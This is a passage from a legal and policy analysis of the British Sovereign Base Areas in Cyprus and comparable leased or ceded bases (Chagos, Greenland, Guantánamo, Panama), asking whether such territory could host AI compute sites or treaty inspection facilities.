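A Resident Judge hears most cases in the areas, and Senior Judges fly out from Britain for serious trials and appeals. Final appeals go to the Privy Council in London. The areas have their own police force and a prison. All but the four most senior police officers are Greek or Turkish Cypriots hired locally, according to the SBA Administration's *SBA Police Service*.

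The table combines the court's rules with those of Annex C.

| What happens | Who tries it |
| --- | --- |
| A British soldier disobeys an order in Akrotiri | Court martial |
| A British soldier's spouse steals from a shop in Dhekelia | The areas' court |
| One Cypriot assaults another in Akrotiri | The areas' court, though the defendant can often choose the republic's courts |
| A British soldier, off duty, robs a shop in Limassol | The republic has the first right |
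| A British soldier commits an offence wholly inside a Site in the republic | British military authorities have the first right |
| A Cypriot civilian breaks into a Site | British forces make the arrest and hand the suspect to the republic |

The areas' court does not automatically hand over Cypriots to the republic. Cyprus Mail's *Bases court rejects Cyprus transfer request* (2022) reports that in August 2022 the court refused to transfer two Greek Cypriots whom a Limassol court wanted on drug charges, noting that the republic has "limited extra territorial jurisdiction".

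Under a SOFA, an employee of a private company who steals model weights from a compute site usually faces the host's courts. Under this system, the same employee in Akrotiri would face a British-run court, whatever their nationality or employer. However, a Cypriot who stole from a private company might still be able to choose the republic's courts, because neither the defendant nor the victim would be British personnel. Because the boundary has no checkpoints, a thief could also take the weights to Limassol within minutes, and the areas' police would need the republic's help there.

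### The European Union's rules

Britain kept the areas out of the European Community when it joined in 1973. This caused a problem when Cyprus joined the EU in 2004, because EU customs law requires a controlled outer border and Appendix O rules out customs posts between the areas and the republic. A protocol to Cyprus's accession treaty solved this by bringing the areas into the EU's customs territory and applying its rules on indirect taxes, farming and fisheries there. Britain agreed to check people who cross the areas' external borders, meaning those not shared with the republic.

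Brexit could have reopened the problem, so a protocol to Britain's withdrawal agreement keeps EU law in force in the same fields. The protocol makes the republic, an EU member, responsible for carrying out and enforcing most of those rules inside the British areas, but not in security and military affairs.

Neither protocol covers AI, so training a model in Dhekelia presumably would not by itself trigger the EU's AI Act. The Act would apply once a company put the model on the EU market. Chips for a commercial site would enter under EU customs and tax rules, which the republic would largely administer.

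### The refugees at Dhekelia

In October 1998, British helicopters rescued 75 people from a ship that had foundered off Cyprus on its way from Lebanon to Italy, and brought them to Akrotiri. Britain recognised some of them as refugees and housed them in old military accommodation in Dhekelia, where some still lived twenty years later. The buildings had been due for demolition in 1999 and turned out to contain asbestos.

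The areas had almost no jobs, schools or public services for the refugees, and the republic at first refused to help. In December 1999 a Ministry of Defence official wrote that Britain was responsible for the refugees but had "no means of discharging that responsibility while they remain" in the areas. Officials suggested moving them to Britain, but the Minister for Europe replied in 2001 that this was "not on politically".

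Under the 2003 memorandum, the republic provides services to later arrivals at Britain's expense. In 2005 the republic agreed to treat the 1998 group the same way, but nobody wrote the agreement down, and the refugees did not trust it. Six of them, including Tag Eldin Ramadan Bashir, eventually sued for admission to Britain.

The British government argued that the Refugee Convention did not apply to the areas because Britain had created them as new entities in 1960. In July 2018 the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument. Britain had extended the convention to the colony of Cyprus in 1956, and the areas were the remainder of that colony. The judges contrasted them with the British Indian Ocean Territory, which Britain had assembled in 1965 from parts of two other colonies. An earlier court had held that the European Convention on Human Rights did not carry over to that territory because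 it was a new political entity.

The refugees won part of their case. The convention gave them rights in Dhekelia but no right to move to Britain, and the court saw no objection in principle to Britain meeting most of its duties through the republic. It asked for further argument on whether Britain could do this without the refugees' consent. According to *Refugees stranded on British Military Base for over 20 years*, by their lawyers at Leigh Day, shortly before the next hearing, in November 2018, the government offered all six and their families, 31 people in total, permission to live in Britain permanently, without admitting liability.

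Britain's sovereignty therefore made it responsible for people it had never planned to look after and could not look after without the republic's help. Likewise, if an AI treaty covered the areas, Britain itself would have to declare any compute cluster there and admit the inspectors, because there is no host state to share the duty. Britain could also sign a treaty without extending it to the areas, as many treaties allow, so other parties would need to watch for that.

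### Power, water and labour

Britain told the court in that case that local Cypriot authorities supply electricity, water and civilian telecommunications to the areas' residents and military bases, and that most infrastructure runs through the republic.

The negotiators of 1960 anticipated some power shortages. The Dhekelia power station is on the republic's territory, but if it cannot supply enough power because it lacks staff, labour or equipment, Annex A lets Britain send in its own until the shortage ends. This would cover a strike, but would not clearly cover a decision by the Cypriot government to give homes priority over a British cluster during a heatwave. The right protects only supplies to British authorities, their personnel and their contractors, so a commercial data centre with no British government contract could not benefit.

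Electricity is probably the tightest limit on a large compute site. Cyprus has no power cable to another country, and its demand peaks at roughly 1,200 megawatts in summer. A 100-megawatt site would add about a twelfth to that peak. Britain could build its own generators inside the base areas and bring in fuel by sea, but this would add cost and give an attacker another target.

Water is also scarce. A joint committee makes recommendations on supplies that affect both sides, including limits on how much each may draw. Annex B requires Britain to employ Cypriots as far as practicable if they are available and qualified, but allows it to bring in staff from the British Isles when necessary. That exception would probably cover specialists in AI hardware but not guards or electricians.

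### Could Britain build a compute site there?

No court or government appears to have applied Appendix O to a data centre, so the answers here are inferences from its wording and Britain's practice.

Britain could lawfully build a data centre in the areas for its armed forces or intelligence services. The areas already contain a signals intelligence station at Ayios Nikolaos, and analysing intercepted signals takes a great deal of computing. The Administrator could authorise construction without a vote or a host state's permission. A private company could run the data centre, since the fourth limit allows enterprises with a military connection. Britain could probably do work for an ally too, as the Royal Air Force once operated a radar in the areas for the US Air Force. But an American agency would gain no sovereignty from the arrangement and would need an agreement with Britain to protect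 its own staff and machines.

Mixed use would be difficult to judge because Appendix O does not specify how strong the connection with "military requirements" has to be. For example, the Ministry of Defence might train a general-purpose model in Akrotiri, and the company that runs the cluster might then sell access to banks. The site would have a good case if it did nine tenths of its work for the ministry, but would look like an evasion if it reserved only a tenth.

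A purely commercial data centre conflicts with the first and fourth limits. It could still get permission, because Britain and Cyprus agreed in 2014 to relax the rules for private landowners. The SBA Administration's *Non-Military Development (NMD)* describes planning zones for housing, industry and tourism, with procedures that match the republic's as closely as possible. The Critic, a British magazine, reported claims that the relaxation breached the 1960 settlement because nobody had asked Turkey to agree. The objection has some political force, but only Britain and Cyprus exchanged the notes containing Appendix O, so Cyprus can presumably release Britain from a promise made there.

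A company would gain little by building there. It would come under a British-run court and police force, but it would follow planning rules much like those a few kilometres away in Limassol, buy the same electricity and lack the military's rights under the treaty. It would also be near an air base that a drone struck in March 2026.

A site that served an international AI treaty is the hardest case. Calling its purpose military would be a stretch if the treaty covered civilian chips and a civilian agency ran the site, though supporters could argue that checking compliance with an arms control agreement is a military purpose. Britain would be much safer with Cyprus's written consent, and would be wise to seek Greece's and Turkey's as well.

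Even with consent to the use, the 1960 notes on the areas' future would limit what Britain could give the agency. Other parties to the treaty, such as China, would be unlikely to trust a neutral facility that British police could enter at will, and would want the agency to control the building. But if Britain gave up "effective control" over any part of the areas, Cyprus could claim that part under the notes. Britain could try to avoid this by granting the agency inviolability while keeping control of the land around it, much as a state does for an embassy. Cyprus could reply that Britain does not effectively control a building it has no right to enter. The two governments would have to settle that point in writing before any chips were delivered.

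## How have the Cyprus bases held up in political disputes?

Britain still holds all the land it kept in Cyprus in 1960, but it has never been able to run the bases entirely as it liked. Most disputes have been about things that cross the bases' boundaries, such as water, money, radio waves and, in 2026, the risk of attack.

### Water and money in the first years

In July and August 1961, less than a year after independence, bombings broke the freshwater pipeline to Dhekelia twelve times, but the base stayed open. The treaty obliged the republic to co-operate in keeping the bases secure, but this did not prevent attacks on a pipe outside British territory.

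The quarrel over money has lasted much longer. In 1960 Britain promised the republic £12 million in grants over five years. It also agreed to consult the republic and review the aid before each later five-year period, and then set the next amount. Britain paid for the first period and then stopped. British governments have said that, after the fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots in 1963 and 1964, they could not be sure that both communities would benefit.

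Cyprus regards the later payments as a debt, and some Cypriots see them as effectively rent. Britain can reply that the text let it decide the amount and never made British title conditional on payment. Cyprus has the better argument about the reviews, since Britain's right to set the amount after consultation does not obviously allow it to stop consulting. No tribunal has ruled on the claim, and non-payment has not affected Britain's control of the land.

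### The coup and the invasion of 1974

On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, led by Greek officers, overthrew President Makarios, who escaped through Akrotiri. Turkey invaded five days later. Britain, which had troops on the island and was a guarantor of the republic's independence, refused a Turkish request to intervene jointly from the bases and did not intervene alone. A House of Commons committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military means to act.

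In 1974, Turkish forces stopped at the edge of Dhekelia to avoid fighting Britain, while the republic lost control of more than a third of the island. This is the best evidence that sovereign status can deter an army, although the British troops on the base probably mattered more than its legal status.

Greek Cypriot refugees from the village of Achna fled into the Dhekelia base area and built a settlement that still exists, despite Britain's declared intention to allow only temporary settlement. Turkish Cypriot refugees camped near Episkopi, in the Akrotiri base area, until 1975, when Britain flew them out and they went through Turkey to the Turkish-held north. Many Greek Cypriots resented this because it helped make the island's division permanent.

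The most serious threat to the bases in 1974 came from the British government, which was short of money. Declassified records show that it wanted to leave Cyprus altogether. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, pressed it to stay.

### Masts, farmland and a resolution

In July 2001 Cypriots protested against plans for new radio masts at Akrotiri, which they feared would cause cancer and harm wildlife. A riot broke out after the base police arrested a Cypriot member of parliament, and dozens of officers were hurt. Britain needed no permit from the republic and went ahead, but it still had to persuade local people, so it joined the republic in commissioning health research from the University of Bristol and the Cypriot health ministry. The researchers reported in 2005 that they had found no evidence of harm from the antennas.

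In 2004 Britain offered to give up 117 of its bases' 254 square kilometres (46%) if Cypriots accepted the Annan Plan, a United Nations proposal to reunite the island. Most of the land was farmland that the military did not need. About three quarters of Greek Cypriot voters rejected the plan, for reasons that had little to do with the bases, and the offer lapsed. Britain also lost the chance to have Cypriot voters approve the rest of the bases for the first time, because the plan would have kept the 1960 treaty in force.

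On 30 June 2005 the Cypriot parliament unanimously passed a resolution on the limits of British sovereignty. It invoked UN decisions on ending colonialism, demanded the unpaid money and denied that the areas have territorial waters. The resolution changed nothing in practice, but the unanimous vote put on record that no Cypriot party was willing to defend Britain's legal position.

### The drone strike of March 2026

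On 1 March 2026, a day after the war with Iran began, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, partly reversed Britain's refusal to let American forces use its bases. In *PM statement on Iran* (2026), he accepted an American request to use them for the "specific and limited defensive purpose" of destroying Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers, but he did not name the bases. AP's *What to know about the recent drone strike on a UK base* reports that this worried the Cypriot government, which had British assurances that the island's bases would not be used. British officials later said the permission covered bases in England and the Indian Ocean.

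That night, just after midnight on 2 March local time, a Shahed drone, an Iranian-designed flying bomb, hit a hangar at RAF Akrotiri. Sources give different dates, almost certainly because Cyprus is two hours ahead of London in winter. FDD's Long War Journal's *Cypriot, Lebanese officials blame Hezbollah for drone attacks on UK base* (2026) puts the strike at about 10:03 pm on 1 March, without giving a time zone. The British defence ministry, quoted in The Wire's *Drone that hit British base in Cyprus wasn't launched from Iran*, puts it at midnight on 2 March. *UK PM says US will not use British bases in Cyprus* (Pollard and Torbey, 2026) gives the time as just after midnight in Cyprus, or 2200 GMT.

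Nobody claimed responsibility. A Cypriot government source told Pollard and Torbey that the drone had definitely come from Lebanon and that Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese armed group, had "most likely" launched it. On 8 March Lebanon's foreign minister also blamed Hezbollah. Middle East Eye's *UK says drone attack on Cyprus base was not launched from Iran* reports that Britain's defence ministry ruled out a launch from Iran and suspected a pro-Iranian militia in Lebanon or western Iraq, but could not establish which. FDD's Long War Journal adds that Iranian officers in Beirut may have been involved, because Israel said it had struck a headquarters there belonging to the Iranian force that runs the Shahed programme. The most likely account is that Hezbollah launched the drone from Lebanon, but Iran's role remains unclear.

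The timing matters because many Cypriots suspected that Britain's decision had brought the attack on them. Starmer denied this in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026), telling parliament that the drone took off before his announcement. That is plausible, because a Shahed flies at roughly 185 km/h and would need about 80 minutes to cover the 240 kilometres from Beirut. But Britain has not published the evidence, and American U-2 spy planes were using the hangar that the drone hit even before the announcement.

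*Iran conflict 2026* (Jennings, 2026) reported that the strike injured nobody and that flights continued. Cypriots were angrier about the lack of warning. Sirens warned people on the base to take cover, but two senior Cypriot officials told AP that Britain had warned neither their government nor the roughly 1,000 residents of the village next to the base. The British defence ministry did not directly answer AP's question about this complaint.

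### Who looked after the people

On 2 March, after defenders intercepted two more drones, the area around the base emptied. Britain moved about 1,100 partners and children into hotels and also moved out non-essential staff, according to Forces News' *Families returning to RAF Akrotiri after substantial increase to defences in Cyprus*. The Cypriot government ordered the evacuation of Akrotiri village, although the village is on British territory, and offered shelter at an army training centre in Limassol. In the republic's own territory, Paphos airport closed for a time, and airlines cancelled more than 60 flights there and at Larnaca.

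Cyprus also suspended the evacuation order on 13 March. Cyprus Mail's *Akrotiri evacuation order suspended* (2026) reported that the interior ministry expected alerts to continue for months and thought it unrealistic to keep the village empty that long. Britain held all the powers of government in the village, but in an emergency Cyprus decided when the villagers should leave and when they could return.

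Greece sent frigates and F-16 fighters to help with defence, and France sent air defences. Britain reinforced the base with helicopters and sent a destroyer, HMS Dragon.

### Talks about the bases, but not about sovereignty

On 20 March President Nikos Christodoulides called the bases "a colonial consequence" and asked for a "frank and open discussion" about their future. Officials speaking privately to AP described a more modest, step-by-step approach that would begin with getting more information about what the bases do. They were not considering abolition for the time being, but did not rule out a deal like the one Britain had made with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, under which Britain would give up sovereignty and lease back its base.

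Britain refused to discuss its title to the bases. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the House of Commons that the base in Cyprus "isn't in question", according to Forces News' *A geo-political lifeline*. Cypriot lawyers disagreed at a Bar Association event in June, where participants heard that Cyprus has strong legal arguments for reopening the issue under modern international law, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus should review British bases status says Bar Association* (2026).

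In July the two governments agreed to upgrade their strategic dialogue and advance talks on issues concerning the bases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus, UK to upgrade strategic dialogue following London talks* (2026). On 20 October Cypriot officials and the British High Commission held the first meeting of a new "structured dialogue" on how the bases operate, the Cyprus News Agency reported. Discussing operations suits both sides, since Cyprus gets regular talks and Britain can say that its sovereignty is not on the agenda.

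Meanwhile, on 15 September, residents of Akrotiri village protested against as many as 68 new antennas near the salt lake. They called them "antennae of death" and complained that nobody had informed or consulted them (Cyprus Mail, *Akrotiri villagers protest planned new British listening antennae*, 2026). The complaint closely resembles the one made in 2001, and the joint health study evidently did not settle the matter for good. A week later Christodoulides asked Andy Burnham, the new British prime minister, to give "serious consideration" to Cyprus's relations with its neighbours when deciding how to use the bases (Cyprus Mail, *Christodoulides tells Burnham to give Republic of Cyprus 'serious consideration'*, 2026).

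In November Christodoulides told *The Observer* that Britain "has not ruled out discussing" the status of the bases, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides* (2026). On 1 December, at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, he again called for Britain to withdraw. Xinhua's *Cypriot president reiterates call for withdrawal of British bases* (2026) reported that Britain still considered the bases' status not open to change. Both accounts may be accurate, since Britain could be willing to discuss the bases' status but not to change it.

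### The best case for each side

Britain's case begins with the treaty. In signing it, Cyprus promised not to demand that Britain give up the areas, and it gained independence in the same settlement. Britain has relied on that bargain for 66 years and has given something back by employing Cypriots, letting the republic run most civilian life and offering nearly half the land to help reunite the island. The bases also help Britain protect its allies and evacuate civilians from the Middle East. If an attack by an armed group led Britain to negotiate away its title, other groups would have a reason to attack other bases.

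Cyprus can answer that its leaders accepted the bases because Britain would not otherwise have granted independence. A promise made to gain independence is a weak reason to bind later generations. More than 10,000 Cypriots live under a British general they cannot vote out, and military decisions made in London can endanger the whole island. According to Cyprus Mail, Christodoulides told the same New York audience that Cyprus is ready to join NATO once political conditions allow, so he cannot fairly be accused of wanting to help Britain's enemies.

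Britain has the stronger case on the text of the treaty, though Cyprus has the better one on how the treaty came about. Experts whom Euronews consulted in September 2026 thought "occupation" too loaded a word and preferred to call the bases a colonial remnant that brings mixed benefits to both sides.

### Title, operation and freedom of use

Britain has kept its full legal title to the bases, and all of their land, despite an invasion, a unanimous parliamentary resolution and a drone incident. Cyprus also has few places to contest the title, because Britain does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in disputes with Commonwealth countries such as Cyprus. The only serious prospects of a smaller British presence came from Britain, in 1974 and 2004.

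The bases have mostly kept running through political disputes. Dhekelia stayed open despite the broken pipeline, and aircraft kept flying from Akrotiri after the drone strike. But Britain has repeatedly needed the republic's help with non-military matters, including water, electricity, refugees and, in 2026, the evacuation of civilians. Cyprus has generally given that help even while objecting to the bases. No Cypriot government has tried to close them by cutting off supplies, so nobody knows how long they could run without Cypriot co-operation.

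How freely Britain can use the bases without the republic's consent is harder to judge, but for its own operations it has had nearly all the freedom it wanted. RAF aircraft flew from Akrotiri to strike Syria in 2018 and Yemen in 2024, and made hundreds of surveillance flights over Gaza. Cypriot governments have said that Britain informs them of military action from the bases, but AP describes this as more a courtesy than an obligation. In the 1970s, Britain did not tell the Cypriot government about the radar it ran for the US Air Force.

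American use in 2026 was more restricted. Starmer told parliament that the United States would not use the Cyprus bases because they were "not suitable". That may have been a military judgement, since American bombers already had well-equipped bases at Fairford and Diego Garcia. It may also have been a polite way to avoid a row with Cyprus, since Britain had already given it assurances. Either way, Cyprus got much the same result as Spain, which used its legal right to refuse.

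The restriction was also narrower than it sounded. Photographers recorded U-2s at Akrotiri on 3 and 5 March, one taking off and one landing. The U-2 is a reconnaissance aircraft, so it can find targets without bombing them. The United States therefore seems to have used the base, though not for strikes. Britain still appears to have been able to help an ally quietly, but not openly without political consequences.

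### A compute site next to an unwilling neighbour

Judging from this record, sovereign status would protect a compute site well against a new government giving notice, which ended many ordinary foreign bases. Akrotiri stayed open while host governments closed American bases elsewhere in those years.

It would do much less to protect the supply lines. A base can operate for a while on stored water and its own fuel, but a large cluster stops when it loses power or cooling. Twelve cuts like those of 1961, each lasting a day, would cost a 100-megawatt site about $80 million at the earnings Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. The controller would want a reserve of cooling water inside the boundary as well as its own generators.

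The site could also endanger its neighbours. If it ran targeting software in a war, an enemy would have a reason to attack it, and people in the next village would share the risk without having any say. The controller could reduce their anger with little effort by connecting the site's alarms to the neighbouring state's emergency system, which would have addressed the main Cypriot complaint of March 2026. It could also tell that state what kinds of work the site does, without giving it a veto.

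Resentment may be the hardest problem to fix, because a sovereign base doesn't need the host's continuing consent. A government that lets a SOFA continue has chosen to keep the base and usually has to defend that choice to its voters, as Japanese governments do over Okinawa. No Cypriot government has ever had to choose whether to keep Akrotiri. Cypriot politicians can therefore demand a British withdrawal without having to deal with the consequences, and few have any reason to defend the base when something goes wrong.

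## Could a new sovereign area, or a long lease, be agreed today?

An independent state can still cede territory to another state if it consents freely and follows its own constitution. Separating a base from a colony or other dependent territory, as Britain did in Cyprus, is much harder to defend today. No state appears to have acquired a new sovereign base by agreement since the 1960s. Governments that want nearly complete control of a foreign site now mostly seek long leases or permanent rights of use.

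### What the law requires

International law does not ban cession, the transfer of territory by treaty. India and Bangladesh exchanged more than 160 enclaves in 2015 and let the residents choose their nationality. In 2018 Belgium and the Netherlands swapped uninhabited land along the river Meuse.

Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side procured it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. The states that negotiated the convention in 1969 condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration but did not extend the rule to it, so a host that signs under threat of tariffs probably can't treat the deal as void.

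The people who live on the land also have a say. Self-determination, the right of a people to choose its political status, is strongest for colonies, but international lawyer Marc Weller argues in Chatham House's *If Trump’s ‘framework’ Greenland agreement relies on creating ‘sovereign’ bases* (2026) that no state can now transfer a significant piece of territory if the local population objects.

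National constitutions can also restrict transfers of territory. France's requires the consent of the population concerned, and Norway's describes the realm as "indivisible and inalienable". Disputes over a transfer can take a long time to resolve. In 2016 Egypt's government agreed to transfer two Red Sea islands to Saudi Arabia, saying they had always been Saudi. An Egyptian court annulled the agreement in January 2017, parliament approved it that June, and the constitutional court ended the litigation in March 2018. For nearly two years, the operator of a compute site on either island could not have been sure which country had sovereignty over it.

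Cession has one legal advantage over a lease. A state can sometimes leave a treaty because circumstances have changed fundamentally, but the Vienna Convention rules out that argument for treaties that establish a boundary, and this exception does not clearly cover leases.

### How the Chagos opinion works

The Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, were part of the British colony of Mauritius until 1965, when Britain detached them so that the United States could have a base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. By 1973 Britain had removed the whole population of at least 1,500 people. Mauritius became independent in 1968. In 2017 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The court gave its advisory opinion in February 2019.

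1. The court could answer although Britain and Mauritius disputed the islands, because decolonisation is the General Assembly's business and not only a quarrel between two states.
2. By the period from 1965 to 1968, colonial peoples had a right to self-determination under customary law. The court relied heavily on Resolution 1514, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1960, and held that it declared the law on this point.
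3. The right covers the colony as a whole. The colonial power may not detach a part of it unless the detachment reflects the free and genuine will of the people.
4. Mauritian ministers had agreed to the detachment, but they governed under British authority. The court held that a colony in that position could not make a real international agreement with its own ruler.
5. The detachment was therefore unlawful and decolonisation incomplete. Britain had to end its administration of the islands "as rapidly as possible".

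Thirteen of the fourteen judges supported these conclusions. The historical record made the fourth step easier. Before British Prime Minister Harold Wilson met the Mauritian leader in 1965, an official wrote that the aim was to "frighten him with hope" of independence.

The advisory opinion was not binding, but it changed British policy. The General Assembly voted 116 to 6 for Britain to withdraw within six months, and in 2021 a law of the sea tribunal treated Mauritius's title as settled. Britain opened negotiations the following year.

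### Does the reasoning reach Cyprus?

Nasia Hadjigeorgiou, a legal scholar, argues that the principles the court applied to Chagos also apply to the British areas in Cyprus. *Why US Sovereign Bases in Greenland Would Violate International Law* (2026), which she wrote with Markus Gehring for Verfassungsblog, calls the legality of those areas doubtful because Britain breached these principles in creating them. The two cases are similar in that Britain kept strategic land while it controlled the process of independence, without a referendum on the land. Archbishop Makarios, who accepted the settlement for the Greek Cypriots, later said he had feared that the alternative was partition.

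Britain's best reply is that Cyprus consented. In December 1959, after Makarios had accepted the settlement, Greek Cypriots elected him president with about two thirds of the vote over an opponent who attacked it. The new republic then signed the treaty as a state, which Mauritius never did for Chagos. The General Assembly told Britain in 1965 not to break up Mauritius, but it raised no such objection over Cyprus in 1960.

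The dates also help Britain. Cyprus became independent four months before Resolution 1514, and the court didn't have to decide whether the customary right already existed in August 1960. Hadjigeorgiou's side can answer that a resolution declaring the law describes law that already existed.

Britain seems to have the better argument, but not an overwhelming one, because the Republic of Cyprus signed on the day it came into existence, with independence at stake, and the 1959 election was not a vote on the bases alone. The UK Supreme Court's ruling in the Dhekelia refugees' case helps Britain in one respect, since it means that Britain did not create a new colony, as it did with Chagos. But it also weakens Britain's argument, because it means that Britain still holds part of an old colony.

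Cyprus cannot sue Britain at the International Court of Justice, but the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could ask the court for another advisory opinion. A compute site in Akrotiri would therefore carry a small legal risk that a site on land ceded by a long-independent state would not.

### The Greenland proposal

In January 2026 officials discussed the Cyprus model for Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. President Trump wanted the whole island, and the White House said he was considering options that included military force (Rasmussen and Jacobsen, 2026, *Greenland Parliament Ratifies Security Deal Agreed With Trump*). He also threatened European allies with tariffs, according to Sutherland (2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark—and What It Means for Greenland's Sovereignty*).

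On 21 January, at Davos, Trump withdrew the threats and announced a "framework" he had discussed with NATO's Mark Rutte. According to Cyprus Mail, The New York Times then quoted a NATO official who compared the concept to Britain's bases in Cyprus, and a second official confirmed that those bases were the model. McLeary and Detsch (2026) also reported in *‘Old wine in a new bottle’* that, according to European officials, the early plan gave the United States a sovereign claim to parts of Greenland. They pointed out that the 1951 defence treaty already let the United States build bases and send as many troops as it needed, once Copenhagen approved.

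Mette Frederiksen, the Danish prime minister, said that Denmark could negotiate on security, investment and the economy, but "we cannot negotiate on our sovereignty". She added that only Denmark and Greenland could decide matters that concerned them.

Weller's main objection was that American title would be insecure. Denmark's parliament would have to approve the loss of territory, and Greenland's authorities would have to be party to the deal. Even then, an independent Greenland could argue, as Mauritius did, that it was still a colony at the time of the transfer and never validly consented. Denmark and the United States could reply that Greenland used up its colonial right to self-determination in 1954, when the General Assembly accepted its integration into Denmark. Weller found this reply weak because Denmark's Self-Government Act of 2009 recognises the Greenlanders as a people with a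 right to self-determination under international law.

He proposed a simpler solution, in which the parties would confirm that the existing base rights were permanent and that an independent Greenland would inherit them. Lawyers call such a right a servitude. It limits what the territorial state can do with its land without transferring title.

Gehring and Hadjigeorgiou went further and argued that sovereign bases in Greenland would be unlawful. They wrote that only the Greenlanders could consent, and that Trump's threats of force meant any consent would not be free. They added that international standards on indigenous peoples require free, prior and informed consent to such a large measure, and that an American enclave would stop Denmark and Greenland from carrying out their environmental duties there.

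Their point about threats is strong for a deal made in early 2026, but it would weaken with time, because a threat voids a treaty only if it procured the treaty. They also argue that, in modern practice, states have abandoned sovereign enclaves in favour of limited military rights. That is true, but it does not show that the law forbids a free people from granting an enclave.

### Commercial use, and the deal that followed

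Trump's idea went beyond the Cyprus model. According to Gehring and Hadjigeorgiou, he wanted "SBAs plus", meaning sovereign base areas that the United States could also develop commercially. An AI company would find such an area far more useful than Akrotiri, where Britain has promised not to allow businesses without a military connection. It would also be harder to justify, because defence is the usual reason for giving a foreign state special rights over land. A government that ceded territory for a data centre would have to explain to voters why an ordinary lease was not enough.

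The agreement that the three governments signed on 22 September 2026 does not transfer sovereignty. Its text, in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*, reaffirms the kingdom's sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination. It lets the United States expand its base at Pituffik and open defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. Either side can propose more areas, and if a joint committee does not agree on them within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

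This is close to what Weller had suggested. The agreement has no end date (Großwald, *United States, Denmark and Greenland Sign the 1951 Defence Agreement's Amendment*, 2026), and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent, according to extracts in Hinderaker's *Terms of the Greenland Deal* (2026). Petersen's *Derfor er Grønlands selvbestemmelse med i forsvarsaftalen med USA* (2026) explains that an independent Greenland is to take over the agreement's rights and duties and remain in NATO. The parties had a reason to spell this out, because a 1978 convention on the succession of states, which few states have joined, provides that territorial arrangements generally bind a new state but makes an exception for foreign military bases.

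Greenland's parliament approved the deal on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. According to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026), Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, leaving only a diplomatic note to Washington before the deal could take effect. For the United States, the deal is an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's approval. Acquiring territory would presumably have needed a vote in Congress.

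Lawyers disagree about how freely Denmark and Greenland agreed to the deal. In the International Bar Association's *Greenland security agreement signals critical moment for middle powers*, Federica D'Alessandra praises a deal with no "sovereign-base territory", while Elsa Wyllie thinks it was probably "the least bad" option for Denmark and Greenland. A future Greenlandic government might argue that the deal was obtained through the threats made in January. That argument would be difficult to make, because the deal was signed eight months after the threats and met no opposition in two parliamentary votes.

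The agreement defines a defence area as one where the United States sets up or operates a military base. A compute cluster that processed data for missile defence would probably qualify, but one that served paying customers would need Greenland's ordinary permission. Critical infrastructure is also among the agreement's "particularly sensitive" sectors. Trump says America's adversaries cannot make sensitive investments on the island without US approval, according to The Straits Times' *US and Denmark reach deal on Greenland, Trump says* (2026). If he is right, the United States may have gained a veto over a Chinese data centre in Greenland without owning any of the land.

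### Leases that grant nearly everything except title

A lease can give a foreign state almost all the powers of a sovereign. The United States obtained two such grants in 1903, and Britain negotiated a similar one in 2025.

| | Guantánamo Bay | Panama Canal Zone | Diego Garcia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the title | Cuba | Panama | Mauritius, once the treaty takes effect |
| Term | Until both states agree to end it or the United States leaves | "In perpetuity" | 99 years, with an option for 40 more |
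| Yearly payment | About $4,085, which Cuba refuses | $250,000 at first, $1.93 million from 1955 | About £101 million on average, in 2025 prices |
| Host's right to end it | None | None | Only for unpaid rent, or for British force or threats against Mauritius |
| Outcome | Still in use | Abolished in 1979 | Signed but not in force |

### Guantánamo Bay

In the February 1903 lease of Guantánamo, the United States recognises Cuba's "ultimate sovereignty", while Cuba consents to American "complete jurisdiction and control" for as long as the occupation lasts. The land may be used for coaling or naval stations "and for no other purpose", and a second agreement that July bars anyone from running a commercial or industrial enterprise there. A commercial AI cluster at Guantánamo would therefore breach the lease, though a naval one might not.

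Cuba had little choice about leasing land to the United States for naval stations in 1903. American troops had occupied the island since 1898, and Washington made the offer of stations a condition of their departure. The two governments replaced the wider treaty in 1934 but kept the lease, adding that the station would keep its area until they agreed otherwise or the United States abandoned it. Cuba's government has regarded the lease as illegitimate since soon after the 1959 revolution. The modern ban on coerced treaties is hard to apply to Cuba's case because it does not cover agreements made in 1903.

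In February 1964, after the US Coast Guard seized four Cuban fishing boats off Florida, Cuba cut off the water supply to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay. The United States brought in water by ship, dismissed many of the base's Cuban workers and built a desalination plant. The base has not depended on Cuba for supplies since then. A compute site could also supply itself, but at greater expense, because a 100-megawatt cluster needs far more power and cooling than a garrison of a few thousand people.

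The Guantánamo lease did not exempt the American government from review by its own courts. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the government argued that foreign prisoners there had no constitutional right to challenge their detention because Cuba was sovereign. The US Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It accepted that Cuba held the legal title, but considered who actually controlled the base, the prisoners' status and the process they had received, and the practical obstacles to a hearing. The majority reasoned that otherwise the government could "switch the Constitution on or off at will" by signing a lease. An American agency that ran a compute site on similar terms should expect American courts to examine how it treated people there.

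### The Panama Canal Zone

Panama's grant was broader than Cuba's but did not last nearly as long. Panama broke away from Colombia on 3 November 1903 with American support. Fifteen days later its envoy, the French engineer Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed a canal treaty in Washington before the Panamanian delegation could reach him. The treaty gave the United States a strip ten miles wide, with all the powers it would have "if it were the sovereign of the territory", and barred Panama from exercising them.

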